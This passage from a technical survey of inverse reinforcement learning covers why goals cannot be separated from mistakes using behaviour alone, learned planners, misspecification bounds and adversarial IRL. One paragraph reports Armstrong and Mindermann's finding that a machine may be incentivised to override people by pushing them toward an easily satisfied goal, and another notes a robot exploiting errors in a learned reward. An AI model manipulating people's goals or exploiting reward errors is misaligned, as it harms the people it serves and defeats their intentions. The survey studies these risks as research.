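The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in a language that encodes the true pair as "00" and everything else as a very long string. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign are short. This restriction does little to weaken their result, because ordinary programming languages meet it and designing a language that favours the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

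A critic on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, raised a more serious objection. Physicists explain the universe's history as laws acting on initial conditions, much as a planner acts on a reward. Physics also has degenerate explanations, such as a law that produces the whole history from any starting point. If the argument is sound, preferring simple explanations should fail in physics too, where most people think it works.

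The critic also pointed out that Armstrong and Mindermann's informal arguments for the conjecture show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. The true pair might itself be that program. Every degenerate pair contains a copy of the policy, so each would then contain the true pair plus some extra code, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the true pair first.

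Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict, and that simplicity also works well for predicting what a person does. Even perfect predictions would not separate the person's goals from their mistakes. The true pair of goals and decision process also determines which actions are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple way to derive this from behaviour.

The critic seems right that the conjecture is unproved. But this leaves little room for simplicity to solve the problem, because the true planner-reward pair and its sign-reversed counterpart differ in length by only a few instructions. Which pair is shorter may depend on something as trivial as whether the programming language expresses rewards or costs. The critic also suspected that simplicity is not enough, partly because the shortest program for human behaviour probably doesn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

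### What people add when they read each other

People constantly infer each other's goals, and often agree about them, even though the theorems apply to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. For example, assuming that people rarely do the worst possible thing for themselves rules out the perverse demonstrator. Such assumptions seem obvious to people, but they are not necessarily easy to write as code.

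What the person is thinking could provide more evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. That is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

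If we could see the procedure Alice followed, we might be able to tell her mistakes from her goals. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below 50%. But to distinguish these, we would have to know that some quantity in her brain stands for "chance of winning", which requires further assumptions. In practice we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, and assume that she isn't perverse.

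The distinction between goals and mistakes matters more when the observer can also influence the person. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switches to a different one. If the agent is rational throughout, X changed what it wants. But if X works like a drug or a threat, the agent may have wanted the first button all along. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives even a little credence to the first interpretation may have an incentive to override people by pushing them towards a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

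### The "easy" goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 through a thought experiment. His *easy goal inference problem* is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He called the problem easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but argued that it was still far from solved.

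Christiano's reason is that accuracy is the wrong target. Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of the mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard, and predictive accuracy can't show whether that model identifies them correctly. Christiano also doubted that a list of human imperfections would be any shorter than a full description of human behaviour. He expected simple error models to work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city.

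One reply is that the machine may not need to model every mistake, because it could give more weight to choices that people find easy. Suppose someone loses $100 for wrongly saying whether the millionth digit of pi is even. A model that allows for limited thinking time will infer that they didn't know the answer, not that they wanted to lose the money. This seems sensible, but it still relies on the normative assumption that easy choices reveal goals better than hard ones.

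### Learning the planner from data

The theorems do not rule out methods that add a little knowledge and learn the rest. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated how much knowledge is needed. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student underestimated how long the paper would take, but an observer who instead assumed that the student overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that they enjoy long nights of writing.

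Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies. Once the network can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, the learner holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the output matches what the demonstrator did on a new map.

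They always assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. In the code, this meant using one network for all of them. They then added one of two further assumptions:

- *The observer knows some of the rewards.* The network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others.
- *The demonstrator is close to optimal.* The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the real demonstrator, with no known rewards.

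The tasks were random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The demonstrators were simulated. One was optimal, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. The other two were hyperbolic discounters. The naive one gave in to small rewards along the way, and the sophisticated one took detours to avoid temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve. Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

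| How the method models the demonstrator | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network starts near optimal, then adapts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
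| Network adapts from an untrained start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact, nearly optimal planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network with an untrained start had neither of the further assumptions. It predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions better than any other method, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless. It also earned the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained no information about the demonstrators, much as with an indifferent planner. The exact planner was the worst at predicting actions but the best at recovering the optimal demonstrator's reward. These results clearly illustrate Christiano's point about accuracy, although the prediction scores are lowered because several actions are often equally good in these mazes.

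Both learned planners did better on average than the networks with a fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate network instead of exact planning. This is true of the six demonstrators without noise. Without knowing their biases, the exact planner recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% of their reward, more than either learned planner did for each of them. But it recovered only 8.7% from the noisy demonstrator with no other bias, and its average over all twelve demonstrators is lower than that of both learned planners. Shah and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too pessimistic about learning the planner, at least when the demonstrator's level of noise is unknown.

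The scoring was also fairly lenient. Rohin Shah said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that a method mostly needed to find the square with the highest reward. He was surprised that knowing 7,000 rewards had helped so little compared with assuming near-optimality. By then he was fairly confident that learning a reward from human behaviour and optimising it perfectly would not work as a complete plan for making advanced AI safe.

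### Learning the goal without learning the planner

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without modelling the planner. Their method needs a set of training tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One neural network condenses the behaviour into a list of numbers, and another uses this list to predict the reward of a given state. They train both networks to minimise the squared prediction error. The behaviour need not be an attempt at the task, as long as it indicates the goal.

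Suppose the training data include many people who stayed in cell 1, of whom 70% wanted to be in cell 3 but thought the door was locked, and 30% liked cell 1. When a new person stays in cell 1, the trained network predicts a reward of 0.7 for cell 3 and 0.3 for cell 1. Staying put is then worth 3, while going to cell 3 is worth $0.3+0.7\times 8.1=5.97$, so the machine goes to cell 3, correcting a mistake without any model of false beliefs.

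Schwarzer and colleagues prove that this works in general. As the number of training tasks grows, the predicted reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. As with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, the best policy for this average also has the highest expected return. The proof requires a sufficiently flexible network, training that finds the best fit, and labelled states from everywhere the machine might go. It also requires the new person's behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. If the behaviour leaves the goal uncertain, the average doesn't remove that uncertainty. In the example, 30% of the people would rather have stayed where they were.

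The experiments used a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each. The score, averaged over time, was 1 for being at the goal and 0 for being no closer than at the start. In one test the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the goal without touching the object. The method scored 0.82, against 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods scored zero or slightly less, but the comparison is unequal because they had no labelled rewards to learn from.

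In a harder test, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal. The method still scored 0.93 on reaching the goal and 0.78 on placing an object there, compared with 0.96 and 0.90 with the true reward. These errors are large but consistent, so a network with enough examples can learn to reverse them, but random errors were harder to undo.

The method needs a lot of data for difficult tasks. With only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score for placing objects fell to 0.02. The learned reward was also sometimes wrong in states the labels didn't cover, and the robot exploited these errors. Networks that predicted the goal's position or the right action, instead of the reward, performed much better with small datasets. With 80 tasks and 10,000 labels, predicting actions scored 0.74 on placing objects and predicting rewards scored 0.50. Schwarzer and colleagues say this is because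 a small error in a reward can completely change which policy is best.

They also repeated Shah and colleagues' 2019 maze experiment, but gave the network the demonstrator's whole policy. For every demonstrator, the network recovered nearly all the reward and at least matched the 2019 method with known rewards. Much of the reward lost in 2019 was therefore due to learning a planner and then working backwards through it, rather than to a lack of information in the behaviour.

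None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the labels serve as a normative assumption. Somebody has to know what the training demonstrators wanted. In a simulator, the programmer knows because they chose the rewards. With people, an experimenter could set the goal by paying demonstrators to achieve it. Filan mentions paying them in lottery tickets. For anyone who maximises expected utility and wants a ticket at all, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, which is not generally true of money.

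The remaining assumption is that people err in the same way when they pursue goals of their own. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption even from one task to another, because people may use rules of thumb specific to each task. Training a network on people steering a robot arm for lottery tickets would provide little basis for judging whether someone who keeps putting off a career change is making a mistake.

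## How much does a wrong model of the demonstrator distort the reward?

An observer cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone, so the observer has to assume a model of how the person behaves. For real people that model will be wrong somewhere, and the mismatch between it and the demonstrator's actual behaviour is called *misspecification*. The problem is manageable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, and better psychology will then steadily reduce it, but even a very good model might not be enough if a slight error can make the reward badly wrong.

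### Tea 73% of the time

Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee every morning and picks tea 73% of the time. If they are Boltzmann-rational, the difference in value between the drinks is

$$Q(\text{tea})-Q(\text{coffee})=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

So tea is worth about 1 unit more if $\beta$ is 1, and 0.5 more if $\beta$ is 2. An observer who assumes the wrong $\beta$ gets the size of the preference wrong but still serves tea. The size would matter if a machine had to weigh the preference against something else, such as the price of tea. In longer tasks too, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues found that their guarantees still hold when the assumed level of randomness is wrong, with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

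Now suppose the person prefers coffee by 1 unit but reaches for tea out of habit. The observer still sees the person choose tea 73% of the time and infers that they prefer tea by 1 unit. The inferred preference has the wrong sign, and observing more breakfasts makes the observer more confident in it.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which deviations each of the three standard models can tolerate, given unlimited data. They judged the inferred reward by two criteria. The weaker one requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

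An observer who uses the Boltzmann model gets the best policies right as long as the person's most likely action in every state is also the best one, whatever the exact probabilities are. The habitual tea drinker doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a procrastinator who spends most days in cell 1 of the corridor while wanting to be in cell 3.

To get the whole ranking right, the observer can be wrong only about $\beta$. Suppose a demonstrator wants to be in cell 3 but presses "left" by accident 27% of the time in every cell, however much the slip costs. An observer who assumes that $\beta=1$ will infer reward B, which pays 1 for each press of "right". Always pressing "right" is still the best policy, but reward B can misjudge the others. Compare these two:

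| Policy | True return | Return under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Dawdles in cell 1, pressing "left" there 95% of the time, then goes to cell 3 and stays | 2.79 | 3.45 |
| Steps back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever | 0 | 5.26 |

The distortion in the reward does not affect a machine that can carry out the best policy, but a machine that has to choose between these two options will choose the useless one.

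The other two models are less robust. Under maximum causal entropy, the full ranking of policies is preserved only if the sole error is a wrong value of $\alpha$, the weight on randomness. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of which errors leave the best policies unchanged. The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard.

None of the three models guarantees that the learned reward will even have the right optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or dynamics. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct values to give similar rewards, but left the question for later work.

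### How a small error can become a large one

Skalse and Abate reached a less reassuring answer in their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured errors on the distance scale introduced earlier, where 1 means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Almost any two rewards are about 0.5 apart, and a reward of zero everywhere is exactly 0.5 from any reward that distinguishes between policies. So an observer who ignored the data would typically be wrong by about 0.5.

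Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, the error in the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds for all three standard models of the demonstrator, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same is true of any error in the assumed dynamics.

The cause is potential shaping, which cancels only at the demonstrator's own discount factor. Two people with a discount factor of 0.9 can behave identically even though their rewards are almost opposites when judged at 0.95. Because their behavior is identical, an observer who assumes 0.95 infers the same reward for both. That reward must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one person's true reward.

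Observers are likely to get the discount factor wrong, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. But the theorem is about the worst case, and in the corridor a wrong discount factor can be nearly harmless. Suppose a demonstrator with $\beta=1$ discounts by 0.9 and gets rewards of 0, 0 and 1 in the three cells. An observer who assumes 0.95, but correctly assumes that the reward depends only on the cell, will infer rewards of about 0.05, 0 and 0.95, so the machine will still go to cell 3.

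Skalse and Abate also studied small errors in the policy itself, which can come from limited data as well as from a wrong model. Under any behavioural model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, two rewards can be at distance 1 and still produce almost the same behaviour. Someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time slightly prefers tea, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers coffee, so a tiny error reverses the conclusion. To prevent this, the observer would have to rule out near-indifference. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size isn't enough, because adding 100 to the value of both drinks makes the reward large without changing the choices.

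### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked almost the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reached a much more optimistic conclusion, although their first result is also negative. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the observer infers with more than half the largest possible squared error.

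The proof places the model's errors at exactly the actions in the dataset. In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Their reward favours low numbers, but they hugely overrate a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes their overall behaviour, but the one action the observer sees falls there, so the observer concludes that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely in practice.

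Their main result is a bound that holds under two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the demonstrations best. The other, *strong log-concavity*, roughly requires behaviour to respond steadily to the reward: if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

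The left side is the average squared difference between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real policy $\pi^*$ is from the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more strongly to the reward. Halving the model's error, as measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward parameters.

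The assumption about steady responses can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a small maze in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A demonstrator who acts purely from habit also violates the assumption, because their actions don't depend on the reward.

The bound can also be very loose. For a person with the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the error in the model by

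$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ the assumed and real discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. In their maze experiments, which used similar numbers, the squared error in the reward could not exceed 4. The theory therefore supports the claim that better models help, but it says little about how good a model has to be.

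### What the experiments tested

The experiments are better evidence that small errors are usually harmless. Hong and colleagues built three mazes of 8 by 4 squares, each with a goal worth 3, a nearer "waypoint" worth 1 and patches of lava that trapped the agent. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the true discount factor was 0.98. The observer had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of going astray and headed for the distant goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In all three mazes, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the demonstrator.

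The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations, and Hong and colleagues repeated each test ten times. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged the effect of their thrusters, and others had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human policy. They blended it with a near-optimal policy in varying proportions, creating a series of increasingly accurate models. The error in the reward shrank as the blend became more human. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because every step in the series moved straight towards the true human policy.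 A psychologist who corrects one bias in a model but overlooks another may not make such steady progress.

### Why the two analyses differ in tone

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Suppose the tea drinker prefers coffee by 0.05, but habit works like a bonus of 0.1 for tea. They pick tea 51% of the time, so the observer infers that tea is better by 0.05. Hong and colleagues' measure, squared error, is only 0.01, while Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the largest possible, because the inferred reward reverses the order of the drinks.

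For a machine that only makes drinks, the first measure seems more sensible, because each wrong cup lowers the person's reward by just 0.05. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so they didn't try to bound a machine's performance in a new environment.

The two papers also treat ambiguity differently. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best, which excludes the pairs of rewards behind Skalse and Abate's results on discounting and dynamics. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds. The first objection is strong because each of Hong and colleagues' experiments inferred only a single number, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so two very different rewards were unlikely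 to explain the same behaviour. Their results are encouraging for problems where the observer already knows nearly everything about the reward, but they do not show that small errors in the model of the demonstrator cause only small errors in the reward when the observer has to infer a whole reward function.

### Irrationality that helps

A demonstrator's bias can help an observer who understands it to infer the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards each, they measured how much probability an observer who knew the bias would give to the true reward. With 30 steps of behaviour, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at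 least when the bias was at its most favourable strength.

A biased person's behaviour may vary more with what they want than an unbiased person's does. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues varied how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into a gap between two cars however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

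| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

There were four possible rewards, so the observer learned essentially nothing from the most far-sighted driver.

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, it often inferred rewards so poorly that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. In one maze, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a bigger one farther away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one, or better.

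This result doesn't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, because Chan and colleagues tested large biases as well as small ones. Their observer also assumed $\beta=10$, which treats a choice worth half a unit less than the best one as about 150 times less likely. This makes the observer very confident, and log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong $\beta$ is harmless when the observer can rescale the inferred reward to compensate, but this observer had to choose from a fixed list of rewards.

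An observer with only a rough idea of the demonstrator's bias usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true of observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength, and of observers who knew that the demonstrator was short-sighted but used the wrong mathematical form for it. All of these demonstrators were simulated, and nobody has yet shown that the same holds for the mixture of biases in a real person.

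### Misreading the person's situation

An observer can understand a person's psychology and still misunderstand their situation. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans list three things that are easy to misread:

- *The actions available.* If an observer thinks that someone could have done something they couldn't, the observer may infer that they dislike doing it. The corridor demonstrator who is too weak to press "right" would seem to dislike pressing it.
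- *The person's information.* Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk.
- *Long-term plans.* Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that says they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

The last example is worrying because the wrong reward reduces predictive accuracy so little. A model that includes the real goal could easily lose its 1% advantage through a small error elsewhere, and an algorithm that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong reward.

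Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One version assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After six days, it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she did it, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the only remaining explanation was that Alice behaved very randomly. Another version, which allowed that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, never became confident that she didn't care.

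In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied in more detail a robot's mistakes about which options a person is choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

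Freedman and colleagues tested this with routes through four simulated grids containing lava. The simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. They measured *regret*, here the return lost compared with a robot given the real set.

| Was the best route open to the person? | How the robot's assumed options differed from the real ones | Mean regret | Largest regret |
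|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | Some extra | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so the mistake usually did no harm. The very large losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst of the options in the robot's model. In one example, the person had only two options, both long routes through lava, and picked the one with slightly less. The robot's model left out the worse route and wrongly included shorter routes with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route through as much lava as possible.

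Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This should prevent the most extreme errors, but it makes the peanut mistake more likely. They also suggest that the robot check its list with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. That might well catch the walk through the lava, but probably not the peanut mistake, because plenty of people do buy the flashy bag on purpose.

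## Why does inverse reinforcement learning struggle with high-dimensional inputs?

In the corridor, the observer always knew which cell the demonstrator was in. Suppose the observer instead has only camera images. A small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, and the reward must be a function of those numbers rather than of three cells. Abbeel and Ng avoided this by choosing a few features by hand, but that requires someone who already knows what matters in the task.

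Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called IRL "exceptionally difficult" to apply to large, high-dimensional problems with unknown dynamics. There are three reasons for this: IRL requires a lot of computation, there are too few demonstrations for so many inputs, and a reward function that takes a whole image as input can fit the same behaviour in many more ways. Faster computers help only with the computation. More demonstrations from the same environment help with the shortage of data but do not remove the ambiguity.

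### The cost of computing a reward

A typical IRL method guesses a reward, works out how someone with that reward would behave, compares this behavior with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess. Xu, Gao and Hsu describe this as two nested loops in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The inner loop is a complete reinforcement learning problem that the method has to solve again whenever the reward changes. Solving it is quick in the corridor, but learning to play a video game from images takes millions of frames.

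Maximum entropy IRL has a further problem. If the dynamics are deterministic, it gives each trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$P_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta},\qquad Z_\theta=\sum_{\tau'}\exp R_\theta(\tau'),$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward function. The normalising sum $Z_\theta$ runs over every possible trajectory. Ten button presses in the corridor give 1,024 sequences, and a computer can avoid listing them by working backwards from the last step, cell by cell. A game with five buttons that lasts 1,000 steps has about $10^{699}$ sequences, and far too many different images to work backwards through. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) calls the sum "typically intractable" in high-dimensional spaces.

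Fortunately, a method can improve the reward without knowing $Z_\theta$. The direction in which to change $\theta$ to make a demonstration $\tau_E$ more probable is

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau_E)=\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_E)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Each update to the reward function raises the reward of what the expert did and lowers the reward of what the current reward function would lead someone to do. A sample of trajectories is enough to estimate the second part of this update, but the sample has to come from a policy that suits the current reward, which brings back the inner loop of finding a policy for each new reward function. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method, samples from a policy that it improves during training and reweights the samples to correct for the policy's imperfections.

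### Few demonstrations, many inputs

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tried to learn rewards for simple video games, including an Atari game, from eight expert trajectories. Each input was four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The input for a simulated humanoid, a hard problem by the standards of robot control, is only 376 numbers.

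Suppose each of the eight trajectories lasted 1,000 frames. Even a reward function that is just a weighted sum of the 28,224 inputs could then assign any set of values to the 8,000 frames, provided that no frame is an exact weighted sum of the others. It could fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be useless on frames outside them.

Pong is much simpler than its images. Tucker and colleagues note that the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, together with the score, are enough to describe the game. The learner, however, has to discover this.

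Does IRL need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning? Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this for environments with a finite number of states. Their aim was to recover the whole feasible reward set, not just one reward. If the data consist of complete expert trajectories, their algorithm needs roughly

$$K\approx\frac{H^3\,S\,\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}$$

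of them. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, $S$ the number of states and $\epsilon$ the error allowed in the values of the states that the expert visits. The term $\log\mathcal N$ measures how large a family of rewards the learner wants to recover, and is at most about $S$. To avoid overestimating rewards on thin evidence, the algorithm lowers its estimate for any state and action that the data rarely contain.

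Apart from $\log\mathcal N$, this resembles the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs when it learns from a fixed dataset, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in this sense. This is encouraging for small problems, but they also prove that, in the hardest cases, every method needs data at least in proportion to the number of states. With 256 shades of grey, there are about $10^{67{,}970}$ possible Atari inputs. Almost none of them ever occur, but those that do are still far too many to visit one by one. A learner therefore has to generalise from the images it has seen to similar ones, and Zhao and colleagues leave that case open.

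Similar images can have very different rewards. In Tucker and colleagues' example, a shot in a video game scores if it touches the target and earns nothing if it misses by one pixel. Rewards in simulated robotics usually change more smoothly, for example with the distance to a goal.

Experts also solve the same problem in different ways. To avoid an obstacle, a player might swerve left in one demonstration and right in another. A learner trained on both, in nearly identical images, may give the two actions a similar reward. The resulting policy might then swerve too little in either direction and hit the obstacle. To prevent this, the learned function needs a sharp boundary between situations that call for left and those that call for right, which is harder to learn.

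### More rewards that fit

A network flexible enough to represent sharp boundaries can also represent many unwanted rewards. When the reward could depend only on the cell, a noisy demonstrator's mistakes were enough to determine it up to an added constant. A network that receives both the image and the button can represent rewards A, B and C from the button swap, each with any potential shaping added. It can also reward something that merely accompanies the goal, such as a red lamp above the heater in cell 3. Even unlimited data from the same corridor would not rule these rewards out.

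One response is Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to each of a range of possible rewards. Until recently, it was confined to small problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on two Atari games and on simpler tasks such as Lunar Lander and highway driving.

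Their method learns a distribution over the values $Q^*(s,a)$ and derives the rewards from it. This direction is much cheaper, because

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

Computing a reward from values takes one subtraction, whereas computing values from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The method starts from values, so it needs less computation. It also estimates the remaining uncertainty about the reward, which helps in choosing the next demonstration to request. It cannot distinguish between two rewards that explain the data equally well.

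### Adversarial IRL, step by step

Fu and colleagues' *adversarial IRL* became one of the standard ways to avoid solving the inner problem in full. It trains two neural networks together. One is a policy $\pi$. The other is a reward function $f$, which forms part of a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the policy:

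$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Mix them with states and actions from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust $f$ so that $D$ classifies the mixture more accurately.
4. Improve the policy a little by ordinary reinforcement learning, using $f$ as the reward.

In practice, the policy's reward is often $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi$. On average, the $-\log\pi$ term rewards randomness, so maximizing this reward gives the maximum-causal-entropy objective with $\alpha=1$.

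Suppose that the expert presses "right" in cell 1 of the corridor 69% of the time, and the untrained policy does so 50% of the time. If both visit the cell equally often, the best possible discriminator assigns a probability of $0.69/(0.69+0.50)=58\%$ that a press of "right" came from the expert. Then $f=\log 0.69$ for "right" and $\log 0.31$ for "left". The policy's reward $f-\log\pi$ is 0.32 for "right" and −0.48 for "left", so the policy learns to press "right" more often. Once it does so 69% of the time, both rewards are zero and the policy stops changing.

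Training improves the policy and the reward together without requiring $Z_\theta$ or the dynamics. The special form of $D$ also matters. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a closely related method from 2016, uses an ordinary classifier. Once the policy matches the expert, the best such classifier outputs 50% for every input, so no reward remains. In adversarial IRL, $D$ also ends at 50%, but $f$ remains as the learned reward.

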